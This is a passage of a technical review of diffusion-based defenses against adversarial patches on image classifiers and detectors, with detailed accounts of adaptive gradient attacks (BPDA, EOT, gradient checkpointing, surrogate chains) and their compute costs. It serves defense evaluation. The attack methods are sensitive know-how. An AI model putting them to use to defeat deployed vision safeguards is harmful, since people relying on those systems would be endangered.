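C_ξ = √( 2d + 4·√(d·log(1/ξ)) + 4·log(1/ξ) )

DiffPAD measures the distance from the patched image because it doesn't have the clean one. The bound on that distance is the same except that the first term doubles to 2ε·|A|. It grows linearly with the area of the patch, which inspired Fu and colleagues' threshold rule.

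The inequality does not guarantee that a patch will be detected, though, because it only sets an upper bound on the error. A patch that the diffusion model restored with no error would still satisfy it. A guarantee would require a lower bound, showing that every harmful patch causes at least a certain error.

The bound is also too loose to rule anything out. Its size depends on T, which Fu and colleagues use for the end of the full forward process. Their proof starts from the noisy image x_T at that point, and they list not having to stop at an earlier step as an advantage of their method. They don't specify the noise schedule, and their code was not yet on their code page in September 2025. If they used the standard schedule, γ is about 10.

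A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has d = 196,608 values, so C_ξ is at least √(2d), or 627. Multiplying by √(e^γ − 1), about 152, gives roughly 95,000 for the last term alone. Two images can differ by at most √d, or 443, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and by at most 887 on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models normally use. The theorem's error bound is therefore more than a hundred times larger than any error that could occur, whatever the size of the patch.

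The original theorem is more informative because DiffPure stops early. At t* = 0.15, the same term is about 326 for an image of this size, below the limit of 887. The term reaches that limit at around t* = 0.33.

The theorem also doesn't match the defense. The proof covers an ordinary denoising chain, which would start from almost pure noise and could produce a completely different picture, so it isn't surprising that the bound is enormous. DiffPAD avoids producing a different picture only because it adds a correction, left out of the proof, that ties the result to the small image.

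The real support for the threshold rule is therefore the experiment, and simple arithmetic can explain why the MSE should rise with patch size. Let a be the share of the image that the patch covers, e_p the average squared error inside it, and e_b the average squared error elsewhere. Then

MSE = e_b + a · ( e_p − e_b )

This increases linearly with a as long as e_p is larger than e_b and neither changes much with patch size. The patches did stand out in Fu and colleagues' examples, but the attacks that produced them were not designed to keep e_p low, which an attacker who knows about DiffPAD would have reason to do.

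Attacks that don't target DiffPAD may still get past it. *IAP* (2025) presents a method for making patches that are hard to see. The researchers generated them against the classifier ResNet-50, with "toaster" as the target label, and ran the images through six patch defenses, including DIFFender and DiffPAD. The attack had a high success rate against all six, while each of the other attacks in the comparison failed against at least one.

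### DISPATCH: rebuilding the whole image

A classifier gives an image one label, whereas an object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. An attacker can therefore make the detector miss a real object, such as a person wearing a patch (a hiding attack), or report an object that isn't there (a creating attack). An image may also contain several patches, one on each person, which would be a problem for DiffPAD's single window.

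*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) is a defense that makes no assumption about the number or shape of the patches. It divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells, each 16 pixels wide in a 512 by 512 image. An inpainting diffusion model hides the white cells and repaints them using the black cells as context, while a parallel run repaints the black cells using the white ones. Combining the repainted cells gives a complete image Ĩ with no pixels copied directly from the input I.

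Small objects can suffer in this process, so DISPATCH keeps as much of the input as it can. This is its rectification stage. It measures the color difference between I and Ĩ at every pixel and smooths the resulting map. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the pixels into two groups so that the values within each group are as close together as possible. The group with the larger differences becomes the mask 𝒜, and the final image is

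Î = 𝒜 ⊙ Ĩ + (1 − 𝒜) ⊙ I

K-means has no threshold to tune. If five pixels have differences of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.35, the algorithm puts the last two in the mask. But it always forms two groups, so DISPATCH repaints part of every clean image too. If the differences in a clean image were 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.10, k-means would still mask the last two.

This did little harm in the tests, where the detectors' average score on clean images rose slightly, from 0.939 to 0.951. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which reflects how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. A perfect score is 1. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to shared training data. The diffusion model and the detectors were all trained on the MS-COCO photo collection, so repainting may make an image more like the detectors' training images.

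When the checkerboard hides a cell in the middle of a patch, the model repaints it using the surrounding pieces of the patch as context, so an attacker still has some influence over what replaces the patch. DIFFender and DiffPAD avoid this problem when they mask a whole patch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that patch-like patterns can remain visible in the checkerboard method's output, although they report that these no longer fool the detector.

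Cell size affects detection accuracy. With a 16 by 16 grid, the larger cells could hide small objects completely, and mAP usually fell by a few points. With a 64 by 64 grid, the model had too little context at each location and left a visible checkerboard pattern. The YOLOv3 detector then scored 0.747 against AdvPatch, a standard hiding attack, compared with 0.903 at the default setting.

DISPATCH uses only five denoising steps and takes 0.32 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, which is fast for a diffusion defense. Fifty steps took 3.16 seconds and gave no better protection. Ma and colleagues suggest that with fewer steps, the model reproduces the patch less faithfully, which makes the patch easier to find.

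The diffusion model may not be essential. Replacing it with a masked autoencoder, a simpler network that also fills in hidden parts of an image, lowered mAP by only about one percentage point in a small test. If that result holds more widely, most of the benefit comes from hiding and rebuilding the image, which many kinds of generative model could do.

### How well DISPATCH worked

For hiding attacks, Ma and colleagues used three detectors and INRIA-Person photographs with a patch on every person. For creating attacks, they used APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches in real places. The table compares DISPATCH with the best result from earlier defenses. PAD and NutNet look for patches without a diffusion model.

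| Measure | No defense | DISPATCH | Best earlier defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding attacks, mAP (higher is better) | 0.686 | 0.893 | 0.872 (PAD) |
| Hiding attacks, average recall (higher is better) | 0.627 | 0.667 | 0.681 (PAD) |
| Creating attacks, any object, success rate | 42.4% | 24.8% | 25.0% (NutNet) |
| Creating attacks, chosen object, success rate | 8.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% (PAD) |

DISPATCH's leads over the best earlier defense are small, and PAD has higher recall in detecting people. But PAD takes more than a minute per image, and no single competing defense did well on both types of attack. DISPATCH's weakest result came against a patterned texture that covers more of the person than an ordinary patch. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, DISPATCH scored 0.818 against this texture and PAD scored 0.888. Enlarging the AdvPatch patch by half also lowered DISPATCH's score considerably,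 but it stayed above 0.6, while the undefended detector's fell below 0.1.

Ma and colleagues also printed a 12-inch patch, attached it to a person, and recorded videos indoors and outdoors. They counted an attack as successful if YOLOv3 did not detect the person with an accurate box and a confidence above 0.9. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of the frames, depending on the conditions. With DISPATCH, it succeeded in 17% to 26%.

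### An adaptive attack that made things worse for the attacker

None of those attackers took DISPATCH into account. For an adaptive test, Ma and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense and added a term to the loss that the attacker minimizes:

L = L_attack + α · mean( ‖ δ − δ̃ ‖ )

L_attack is the ordinary loss for fooling the detector, δ is the patch, and δ̃ is the same area after DISPATCH has repainted it. The new term favors patches that repainting leaves unchanged, which should keep them out of the mask, and α sets the weight of that term. The table shows YOLOv3's mAP, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. NatPatch is an attack that uses natural-looking images.

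| Attack | Defense | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | None | 0.498 | 0.761 | 0.802 | 0.857 |
| AdvPatch | DISPATCH | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.904 |
| NatPatch | None | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0.808 | 0.826 |
| NatPatch | DISPATCH | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.868 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that DISPATCH is robust to adaptive attacks because the attacker's two goals conflict. During training, the gradients of the two loss terms largely opposed each other, so a step that helped with one goal tended to hurt the other. The losses had not converged after 5,000 iterations.

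Against DISPATCH, every adaptive attack in the table did slightly worse than the attack with α = 0, which ignores the defense. An attacker who knows the defense can always use the ordinary patch, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well. These results are therefore stronger evidence that the adaptive attacks were poorly designed than that DISPATCH is robust.

One likely problem is that the weights were too large. At α = 0.5, the smallest nonzero weight tested, the AdvPatch patch had already lost more than half of its effect on the undefended detector. Smaller weights might have kept more of that effect while still making the patch harder to find.

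L_attack is also computed on the wrong image. It measures the detector's response to the original patched image, which a protected detector never receives. An attacker could instead run DISPATCH on the patched image, pass the result to the detector, and optimize the patch for the detector's final output. The patch could then appear in the mask, as long as its repainted version still caused an error.

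In Ma and colleagues' examples, DISPATCH marked less of the NatPatch patches as α increased, which shows that an attacker can influence localization. The opposing gradients show a conflict only along the path this optimization took, so they don't rule out a patch that both escapes the mask and fools the detector.

### Newer defenses from 2026

*Diffbias*, published in the journal *Neurocomputing* in May 2026, looks for the patch in the errors that the diffusion model makes while denoising. There is a close connection to DiffPAD's restoration error. A defender who adds noise ε to an image x_0 knows exactly what the network should predict. Substituting the noisy image into the one-step formula for x̂_0 gives

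x̂_0 − x_0 = ( √(1 − ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t ) · ( ε − ε_θ(x_t, t) )

In a one-step estimate, an error in the predicted noise carries over to the restored image, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. On the standard schedule, this factor is about 0.5 at t* = 0.15 and 3.4 at t* = 0.5, so a prediction error that is barely visible at one timestep can be obvious at another.

Diffbias chooses the most informative denoising steps for each image. It rates how abnormal the path from noise to image looks in each region, using a score that combines two quantities modeled on kinetic and potential energy. It also compares regions and steps with one another to suppress background noise. The same diffusion model then repaints the patch. The developers report state-of-the-art detection results on INRIA, COCO2017 and APRICOT, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The abstract does not mention an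 adaptive attack, and results against existing patches would not show how Diffbias performs against an attacker who tries to keep prediction errors low.

Another defense from 2026 uses diffusion only for the repair. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues argue that existing defenses often mark harmless areas, such as faces and shop windows, as patches because they don't understand what a picture shows. Their method, SATED, gives the image to Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also processes images, along with a written description of typical patches. According to the description, a patch covers a limited area, serves to mislead a vision model, and doesn't fit the scene in meaning or style.

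The language model lists suspicious areas and checks whether each has a plausible connection to its surroundings. It marks the areas that don't with boxes and points, and writes an instruction for removing them. A segmentation model turns the boxes and points into a precise mask, and FLUX.1-fill, a newer inpainting model than Stable Diffusion's, repaints the masked area according to the instruction. None of these models needs additional training.

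In one test by Jing and colleagues, NutNet noticeably marked harmless areas in 95% of the images, PAD in 93% and SATED in 1%. SATED's localization overlap ranged from 77% to 90% in their three main tests, and no other defense in the comparison exceeded 39%. The comparison did not include DIFFender, DiffPAD or DISPATCH.

SATED also missed some patches, finding only 65% of those that showed Ivysaur, a cartoon creature. A language model that looks for things out of place might be easier to fool with a patch that suits the scene, such as a printed logo on a shirt.

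Repainting contributed more here than it did in DiffPAD. On YOLOv8, filling the masked areas with black instead of repainting them reduced mAP by 1.5 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the patch. Black fill can itself cause detection errors. Ma and colleagues found that detectors sometimes reported PAD's blacked-out areas as objects.

Jing and colleagues report that they designed an adaptive attack against SATED and that it had almost no effect, but they do not describe the attack or give any numbers.

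## Why is it costly to attack these defenses with gradients?

To attack a defended classifier with PGD, the attacker needs to know how a small change in each patch pixel would change the classifier's loss. For an undefended classifier, this takes one forward and one backward pass. If DIFFender or DiffPAD cleans the image first, the attacker also has to trace the change through dozens of calls to a large diffusion network, fresh random noise and at least one hard threshold.

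Each of these difficulties has a workaround, but the exact workarounds take a lot of computation, and those that take less only approximate the gradient. An attack with a bad gradient tends to fail, which leads to gradient masking, where the defense seems robust even though adversarial inputs still exist.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that results from how a defense is built. They describe three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defense makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use after passing through a very long computation.

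Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses with claimed white-box robustness from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

A diffusion patch defense can have all three problems at once: a mask that comes from a threshold, denoising that uses random noise, and a long denoising chain.

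A defense may be masking its gradients if a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, or if an attack with no limit on the size of the change ever fails. Nie and colleagues checked DiffPure for the first symptom with Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes. It succeeded less often than their gradient attack, and they concluded that DiffPure was insensitive to gradient masking. But this check only detects gradients so bad that random search does better than an attack that uses them. Later attacks with better gradients succeeded far more often than either Square Attack or their gradient attack.

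### Memory, time, instability and randomness

Suppose a denoising chain starts from a noisy image x_N and produces a clean image x_0 in N steps. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss L at the start of the chain:

∂L/∂x_N = ∂L/∂x_0 · J_1 · J_2 · … · J_N

J_k is the Jacobian of the step from x_k to x_(k−1), a table of how much each output value changes with each input value. The software multiplies the gradient by these Jacobians one at a time, starting with the step nearest the classifier, without ever writing out the enormous tables.

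Backpropagation needs the activations, the values that every layer computed on the forward pass, and normally keeps all of them in memory. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of network calls. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), a paper on protecting photographs from image generators, reports that five denoising steps needed up to 25 gigabytes for a 2-gigabyte diffusion model working on 256 by 256 images. At that rate, DiffPAD's 40 calls would need about 185 gigabytes, more than two of the largest A100 graphics processors can hold.

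Gradient attacks on these defenses are also slow, because each PGD step changes the patch and the defense has to process the image again from the beginning. Nie and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds per ImageNet picture for a ResNet-50 classifier alone, and 17.1 seconds with DiffPure at t* = 0.15. At those speeds, a 100-step attack goes from about six seconds to almost half an hour per image, even without the backward passes. Because attacks take so long, Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 images.

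The gradient can also become unstable because it is a product of many Jacobians. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step would shrink it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 would grow it about 14,000-fold.

Problems arise when the gradient shrinks in some directions and grows in others. A uniform change of scale would do little harm, since PGD uses only the sign of each component. When the two factors above compound over 100 steps, the ratio between the results reaches about 500 million. Because 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, the smaller contribution disappears when the two are added. DiffPAD's chains should suffer much less from this, because the same factors compound to only 0.12 and 6.7 after 20 steps.

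Finally, every run of the defense draws new noise and gives a different gradient. Averaging n runs reduces the random error only by a factor of √n, so an attacker who wants to halve the error needs four times as many runs.

### BPDA: leaving the defense out of the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, avoids the memory and stability problems by not differentiating the defense at all. Let g be the defense and f the loss of the classifier behind it. The simplest version uses

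∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker runs the real defense, gives the cleaned image z to the classifier and computes the gradient with respect to z. On the backward pass, the attacker treats the defense as the identity function and applies this gradient directly to the original image x.

BPDA has to run the real defense on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. Each attack step therefore includes one full run of the defense. BPDA also often needs more steps, since each one goes in a slightly wrong direction.

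Fu and colleagues ran the ordinary AdvP and LaVAN attacks for 500 steps, but ran the BPDA versions against DiffPAD for only 100. They don't give a reason, but running time is a likely one.

The identity is a reasonable stand-in for a defense that changes the image only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how several defenses respond to clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression preserve most of the image's structure and stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make stronger, structured changes. The paper gives this as the reason BPDA works well against filters and compression but much less well against diffusion purification.

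BPDA's identity stand-in, which treats the defense as if it returned its input unchanged, is least accurate inside the patch, where the attacker most needs a good gradient. Suppose a patch pixel has a value of 0.9 and DiffPAD masks it and repaints it as 0.3. BPDA calculates that the classifier's loss would rise if the repainted pixel were brighter, so the attacker raises the patch pixel to 0.91. DiffPAD masks it again, and the classifier still receives 0.3, apart from random variation. The gradient also doesn't show the attacker how to make the patch harder to find, because the identity stand-in ignores how the mask depends on the patch.

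In Fu and colleagues' BPDA test, DiffPure and JPEG compression did much worse than DiffPAD. They suggested that gradients are easier to approximate for defenses that make subtle changes throughout the image than for those that make drastic changes in one area. If that is right, some of DiffPAD's advantage in the test came from the attacker having a worse gradient. DiffPure also leaves most of a patch visible, so the identity function approximates it fairly well in the patch region, though it is a poor approximation of how DiffPure removes faint perturbations.

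### Differentiating through a threshold

A tiny change in a cell's difference value D almost never carries it across DIFFender's threshold θ, so the mask stays the same and its derivative is zero. Even an attacker with enough memory to differentiate the whole defense exactly would therefore learn nothing from the gradient about how to escape localization. If the mask covered the entire patch, the gradient would be zero for every patch pixel.

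The straight-through estimator is a common remedy. It applies the real threshold on the forward pass but treats it as the identity function, with a derivative of 1, on the backward pass. For example, suppose θ is 0.5 and a patch cell has D = 0.8. The true derivative is zero because the cell would still be masked at D = 0.79. From the straight-through derivative, an attacker can tell that lowering D leads toward an unmasked cell, but not that the cell will stay masked until D falls below 0.5.

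Athalye and colleagues describe BPDA with the identity as this same estimator applied to a whole defense. More generally, BPDA accepts any differentiable stand-in. For a threshold, an attacker could use a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around θ. The attacker could then replace only the threshold and differentiate the rest of the localization stage properly to find which patch pixels to change to lower D. DIFFender's developers needed something similar to tune the prompts, so they kept the mask values continuous during tuning.

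DiffPAD's area estimate and window position also take only whole-number values, so a gradient attack needs a separate smooth approximation for each.

### EOT: averaging over the noise

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, is the usual answer to randomness. Instead of the loss in one particular run, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the noise that the defense might draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n runs:

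∇E[ f(g(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(g(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i ∇f(g_i(x))

Here g_i is the defense with the noise from run i. EOT adds no systematic error, but its random error, which shrinks as 1/√n, can still be large.

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1, and the gradients computed in separate runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. A single run gives the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 67%, 100 runs to 84%, and 400 runs to 98%.

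An attacker doesn't need the right gradient sign for every pixel at every step, because errors in different directions partly cancel over many PGD steps. The attacker can therefore use a fixed amount of computation for a few accurate steps or many rough ones, and it isn't obvious in advance which is better.

Evaluators usually choose n, the number of runs, by raising it until robust accuracy stops falling. For DiffPure, Nie and colleagues found that accuracy stopped falling at five runs for ℓ∞ attacks and at 20 for StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colors. The number of runs made no difference for ℓ2 attacks. They used 20 for all three.

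However, they measured this with gradients from the adjoint method, which later evaluators found to be flawed. Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error, so accuracy can level off while the attack is still weak. Similarly, when BPDA is combined with EOT, averaging 1,000 runs with the identity stand-in would reduce the noise in the gradient but not the error introduced by the stand-in.

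### The adjoint method: solving a second equation

Nie and colleagues wanted to attack DiffPure with gradients from its denoising process, which BPDA does not use. DiffPure treats denoising as a stochastic differential equation, which describes how the image changes over time as the sum of a predictable change and random noise. A numerical solver computes the result in small steps from t* to 0.

The adjoint method starts from the purified image and the classifier's gradient at t = 0, then solves two equations together from t = 0 back up to t*. The first retraces the image's path using the same noise. The second updates z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time t, using the Jacobian ∂f_rev/∂x along that path. Here f_rev is the drift, the non-random part of the image's change at time t. Because the solver reconstructs the path as it goes, it doesn't have to store activations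 from earlier steps. Memory use therefore stays the same however long the chain is, but running time still grows with its length.

The method's weak point is that the solver doesn't retrace the path exactly. For example, if a quantity x decays according to dx/dt = −x, each step of size h in the simplest solver multiplies x by (1 − h), and each step back multiplies it by (1 + h). A round trip therefore multiplies x by (1 − h²) for every step. The solver returns to 90% of the starting value with ten steps of 0.1, and to 99% with 100 steps of 0.01. In a diffusion model, a similar error means that the method evaluates the network's Jacobians at images that never occurred on the forward pass.

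Nie and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer. If the data follow a bell curve with variance σ₀², the exact gradient is

∂x(0)/∂x(t*) = σ₀² · √ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ + σ₀² · ᾱ)

where ᾱ is the value at t*. The error of the adjoint gradient shrank steadily as the solver's steps became smaller. For DiffPure they used steps of 0.001, and they report that robust accuracy hardly changed with steps of 0.0001.

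This is limited evidence about a real defense, because the pull on x is a simple linear function in the test problem, whereas in DiffPure it comes from a deep network with many thousands of inputs. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that attacks with directly backpropagated gradients were much stronger than attacks using the adjoint method, and they blame that method's dependence on the numerical solver. The step size alone may not explain the difference, because it mattered little in Nie and colleagues' check.

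Lee and Kim also give an example from SODEF, a defense that doesn't use diffusion. Under an attack with adjoint gradients, SODEF appeared to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%. With direct backpropagation, accuracy fell to 49.3%, so the defense had made the classifier easier to attack.

The adjoint method is also poorly suited to patch defenses. It requires a continuous equation, while DIFFender and DiffPAD use samplers with a fixed set of discrete steps. It doesn't help with computing gradients through thresholds either.

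### Gradient checkpointing: computing everything twice

For a chain of separate steps, there is a way to save memory without approximating anything. Gradient checkpointing keeps only the image after each denoising step and discards the activations inside the network. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, applied it to diffusion purification (they are a different team from DIFFender's). Their attack works as follows:

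1. Run the whole defense once and store each intermediate image.
2. Take the last denoising step, run it again from its stored input and keep the activations this time.
3. Backpropagate the gradient through that one step, then free the memory.
4. Repeat for the step before it, until the gradient reaches the input.

The repeated run has to use the same random noise as the original one, or the gradient would belong to a different image. The intermediate images take little memory. A 256 by 256 color image in 32-bit numbers takes less than 1 megabyte, compared with several gigabytes for the activations of a single network call.

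Kang, Song and Li compared checkpointing with standard backpropagation on a GPU with 49 GB of memory, using batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images.

| Denoising steps | Memory, standard | Memory, checkpointing | Time, standard | Time, checkpointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 GB | 2.8 GB | 0.45 s | 0.44 s |
| 10 | 23.7 GB | 2.7 GB | 0.83 s | 0.85 s |
| 20 | 38.8 GB | 2.8 GB | 1.80 s | 1.82 s |
| 30 | no result | 2.9 GB | no result | 2.67 s |
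| 1,000 | no result | 3.9 GB | no result | 85.81 s |

Checkpointing added almost no time in this test. Kang, Song and Li explain that the backward pass takes much longer than the forward pass, so an extra forward pass makes little difference.

Memory is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid exact gradients, but computing time still is. At the rate in the table, one gradient through a 100-step chain would take nearly nine seconds per batch. An attack with 100 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step would take about five hours per batch, or about 155 hours for 512 of these tiny images.

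Checkpointing also doesn't stabilize the gradient. Kang, Song and Li considered placing extra classifiers along the chain, so that part of the gradient would have a shorter way to travel. An ordinary classifier doesn't work on half-denoised images, though, and training one for every noise level would be too expensive. They add a second loss instead:

L = L_cls + λ · L_dev

L_cls is the usual classification loss. L_dev measures the distance between the partly denoised image and the noised image at the same noise level, for several noise levels. Raising L_dev makes the diffusion model reconstruct the image badly. Because L_dev is computed partway through the denoising chain, its gradient passes through fewer steps. The gradient of L_cls is as unstable as before.

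The instability doesn't seem to make gradient attacks impractical. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses checkpointing to compute the exact gradient of the whole pipeline, including the classifier, and recommends this over approximations that leave out the diffusion process.

### The surrogate process: attacking a shorter chain

Lee and Kim's surrogate process reduces the number of network calls, which none of the exact methods does. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones with similar results, so the attacker can replace a chain of 100 calls with one of, say, 10 and backpropagate through it directly. This cuts both time and memory by about 90%, and the attacker can use the saved computation for more random runs. Lee and Kim add that a shorter chain is also less random, because the sampler adds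 noise fewer times.

The gradient is exact for the short chain but only approximate for the real one. The short chain is a much closer match than the identity because it uses the same diffusion network and removes the same amount of noise. The approximation should be better for smooth changes to the image than for fine details that depend on the individual steps. The attacker still has to check the finished image against the full defense.

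Lee and Kim recommend direct backpropagation through the full defense when memory allows, and the surrogate process rather than the adjoint method when it doesn't. In both cases they combine the gradient with PGD and EOT. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a modified diffusion purifier, argues that evaluations of DiffPure were still inadequate because the surrogate attack did not compute the full gradient and the earlier checkpointing attacks used too few steps or random runs. ADBM's own evaluation uses checkpointing with more steps and more random runs.

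So an attack can use the right gradient and still be too weak because the evaluator stopped it early. To judge an evaluation's strength, readers need to know how many attack steps and random runs it used, as well as whether its gradients were exact.

### What a strong attack on DiffPAD would cost

Fu and colleagues' published running time allows a rough estimate. DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds per image, and they tested it on 512 images with 100 attack steps. With 20 random runs per step, the forward passes alone would take

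100 × 20 × 2.45 s × 512 ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 700 GPU-hours

With a single run per step, the figure is about 35 GPU-hours. These numbers assume that one GPU processes one image at a time, and batching would probably be faster. On the other hand, Fu and colleagues used four A100s and don't specify whether the 2.45 seconds is for one GPU or all four.

BPDA needs only forward passes through the defense, but computing exact gradients also requires backpropagating through it. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and checkpointing adds one more forward pass, so exact gradients require roughly four times as much computation in the defense as BPDA.

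| Attack on 512 images, 100 steps | 1 random run per step | 20 random runs per step |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA (forward passes only) | 35 GPU-hours | 700 GPU-hours |
| Exact gradients with checkpointing | 140 GPU-hours | 2,800 GPU-hours |

A complete evaluation would multiply these figures by six if it followed Fu and colleagues, who ran two adaptive attacks and averaged three repeats of each DiffPAD experiment. At 20 random runs per step, it would take about 4,200 GPU-hours with BPDA and almost 17,000 with exact gradients. A surrogate with five network calls per stage instead of 20 would reduce the total by about three quarters.

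This is a lot for an academic group that wants to add one more result to a table, and the computation required still influences how researchers test diffusion defenses. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) presents a defense for systems that detect faked speech. It purifies a recording lightly and checks how much the detector's score shifts. If the shift exceeds a threshold, it purifies the recording more strongly. Like a patch defense, it first decides whether something is wrong and then repairs it.

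Kayhan and Yan chose BPDA with EOT for their adaptive attack because backpropagating through the denoising process takes a lot of computation. They also limited the attack to 20 PGD steps with eight random runs per step, or 160 runs per recording, compared with 2,000 per image in the estimate for DiffPAD. They tested 240 recordings and two of their three detectors, and left out a competing defense that needs three diffusion passes. The forward pass included the threshold, but the identity function used in the backward pass gave the attacker no gradient for staying below it.

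Even this reduced attack raised the sum of one detector's error rates on clean and attacked recordings to 25.0%, from 5.6% under ordinary attacks. A simple defense that rounds the audio values did better, at 20.0%.

The heavy computation these attacks require limits what evaluators can measure, but it doesn't make a defense secure. An evaluator has to attack hundreds of images to estimate robust accuracy, whereas a real attacker may need only one patch. By the same estimate, attacking a single image through DiffPAD with 100 steps and 20 random runs would take about 80 minutes with BPDA and five to six hours with exact gradients. A patch that works in many scenes would take longer to train, but the attacker could then print it as often as needed.

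The attacker may also find a method that needs less computation than the one the defender had in mind. DiffPure's long chain was once a serious obstacle to gradient attacks. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes to the image. In this test, the attack averaged only 20 random runs.

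## How robust did these defenses look in their authors' tests and in an outside benchmark?

The DIFFender and DiffPAD papers both test their defenses with adaptive attacks that approximate gradients using BPDA. Under the AdvP attack, the classifier recognized about nine images in ten with either defense. An outside group later rebuilt DIFFender for object detectors and got much weaker results, even against patches made without accounting for the defense.

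### DIFFender under its developers' attacks

Kang and colleagues used 512 ImageNet images that every classifier in the test labeled correctly, so accuracy without a defense or an attack was 100%. The patches covered 5% of the image, and the attacks ran for 100 steps. The AdvP and LaVAN attacks were adaptive. Against DIFFender, they combined BPDA with the straight-through estimator, which lets gradients pass through the mask threshold. In the non-adaptive attacks, GDPA and RHDE, the attacker made the patch for the undefended classifier and knew nothing about the defense.

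The table gives Inception V3's accuracy in percent. LGS smooths areas with abrupt changes in brightness, FNC limits unusually strong signals inside the classifier, SAC uses a network trained to outline patches, and Jedi looks for areas with unusually irregular texture.

| Defense | Clean | AdvP (adaptive) | LaVAN (adaptive) | GDPA (non-adaptive) | RHDE (non-adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 48.8 | 0.4 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 13.3 |
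| LGS | 87.9 | 55.5 | 50.4 | 67.2 | 49.6 |
| FNC | 91.0 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 46.5 |
| DiffPure | 65.2 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| SAC | 92.8 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 41.0 |
| Jedi | 92.2 | 67.6 | 20.3 | 74.6 | 47.7 |
| DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

DIFFender had the highest accuracy under all four attacks, though it beat Jedi under GDPA by just two images out of 512. It also came first with Swin-S, a transformer classifier, where its accuracy was 94.5% under AdvP, 85.9% under LaVAN, 82.4% under GDPA and 70.3% under RHDE.

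The GDPA column provides little evidence of how robust any of the defenses are, because the attack was weak. On two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, accuracy under GDPA was 73.8% and 76.2% with no defense, and DIFFender raised each by less than three percentage points. Li and Ji, who developed GDPA, had reported a 96.3% success rate on ImageNet with much smaller patches.

The AdvP results are also odd. With Swin-S, DIFFender's accuracy was 94.5% under attack and 93.8% on clean images. With ResNet-50, it was 83.2% under attack and 83.6% on clean images. An attacker who optimizes a patch for one image can always fill it with the original pixels, which gives back the clean image. A well-optimized attack should therefore cause at least as many errors as there are on clean images, apart from the randomness in the defense. The higher accuracy under attack for Swin-S amounts to only about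 four images, which could be chance. But on these two classifiers, 100 steps of adaptive attack caused essentially no more errors than DIFFender makes on clean images.

It isn't clear how much averaging the attacker did. In the 2023 versions of the paper, Kang and colleagues wrote that they combined BPDA with EOT, which averages gradients over several random runs. The main text of the later version mentions only BPDA and the straight-through estimator, but its results are the same as those of December 2023, so probably the attack was the same and the later description just leaves out EOT. The experimental setup in the first version doesn't give the number of runs per step. That version used only 256 images because adaptive attacks on DIFFender took so much computation.

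Kang and colleagues also tried DIFFender on face recognition without retuning the prompts. On LFW photographs, it raised accuracy from 56.3% to 81.1% under the GDPA attack and from 42.8% to 60.7% under RHDE, with no errors on clean faces. For a physical test, they computed adversarial stickers digitally and put them on ten kinds of real object. Depending on angle and distance, Inception V3 recognized the objects in 28.9% to 41.8% of the frames without a defense and in 73.8% to 80.9% with DIFFender.

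### Taking DIFFender apart

An ablation study removes one part of a system at a time to measure what the part contributes. The table shows Kang and colleagues' ablations on Inception V3. In the version without restoration, DIFFender sets the masked area to zero instead of repainting it.

| Version of DIFFender | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |
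| No restoration | 86.3 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 48.0 |
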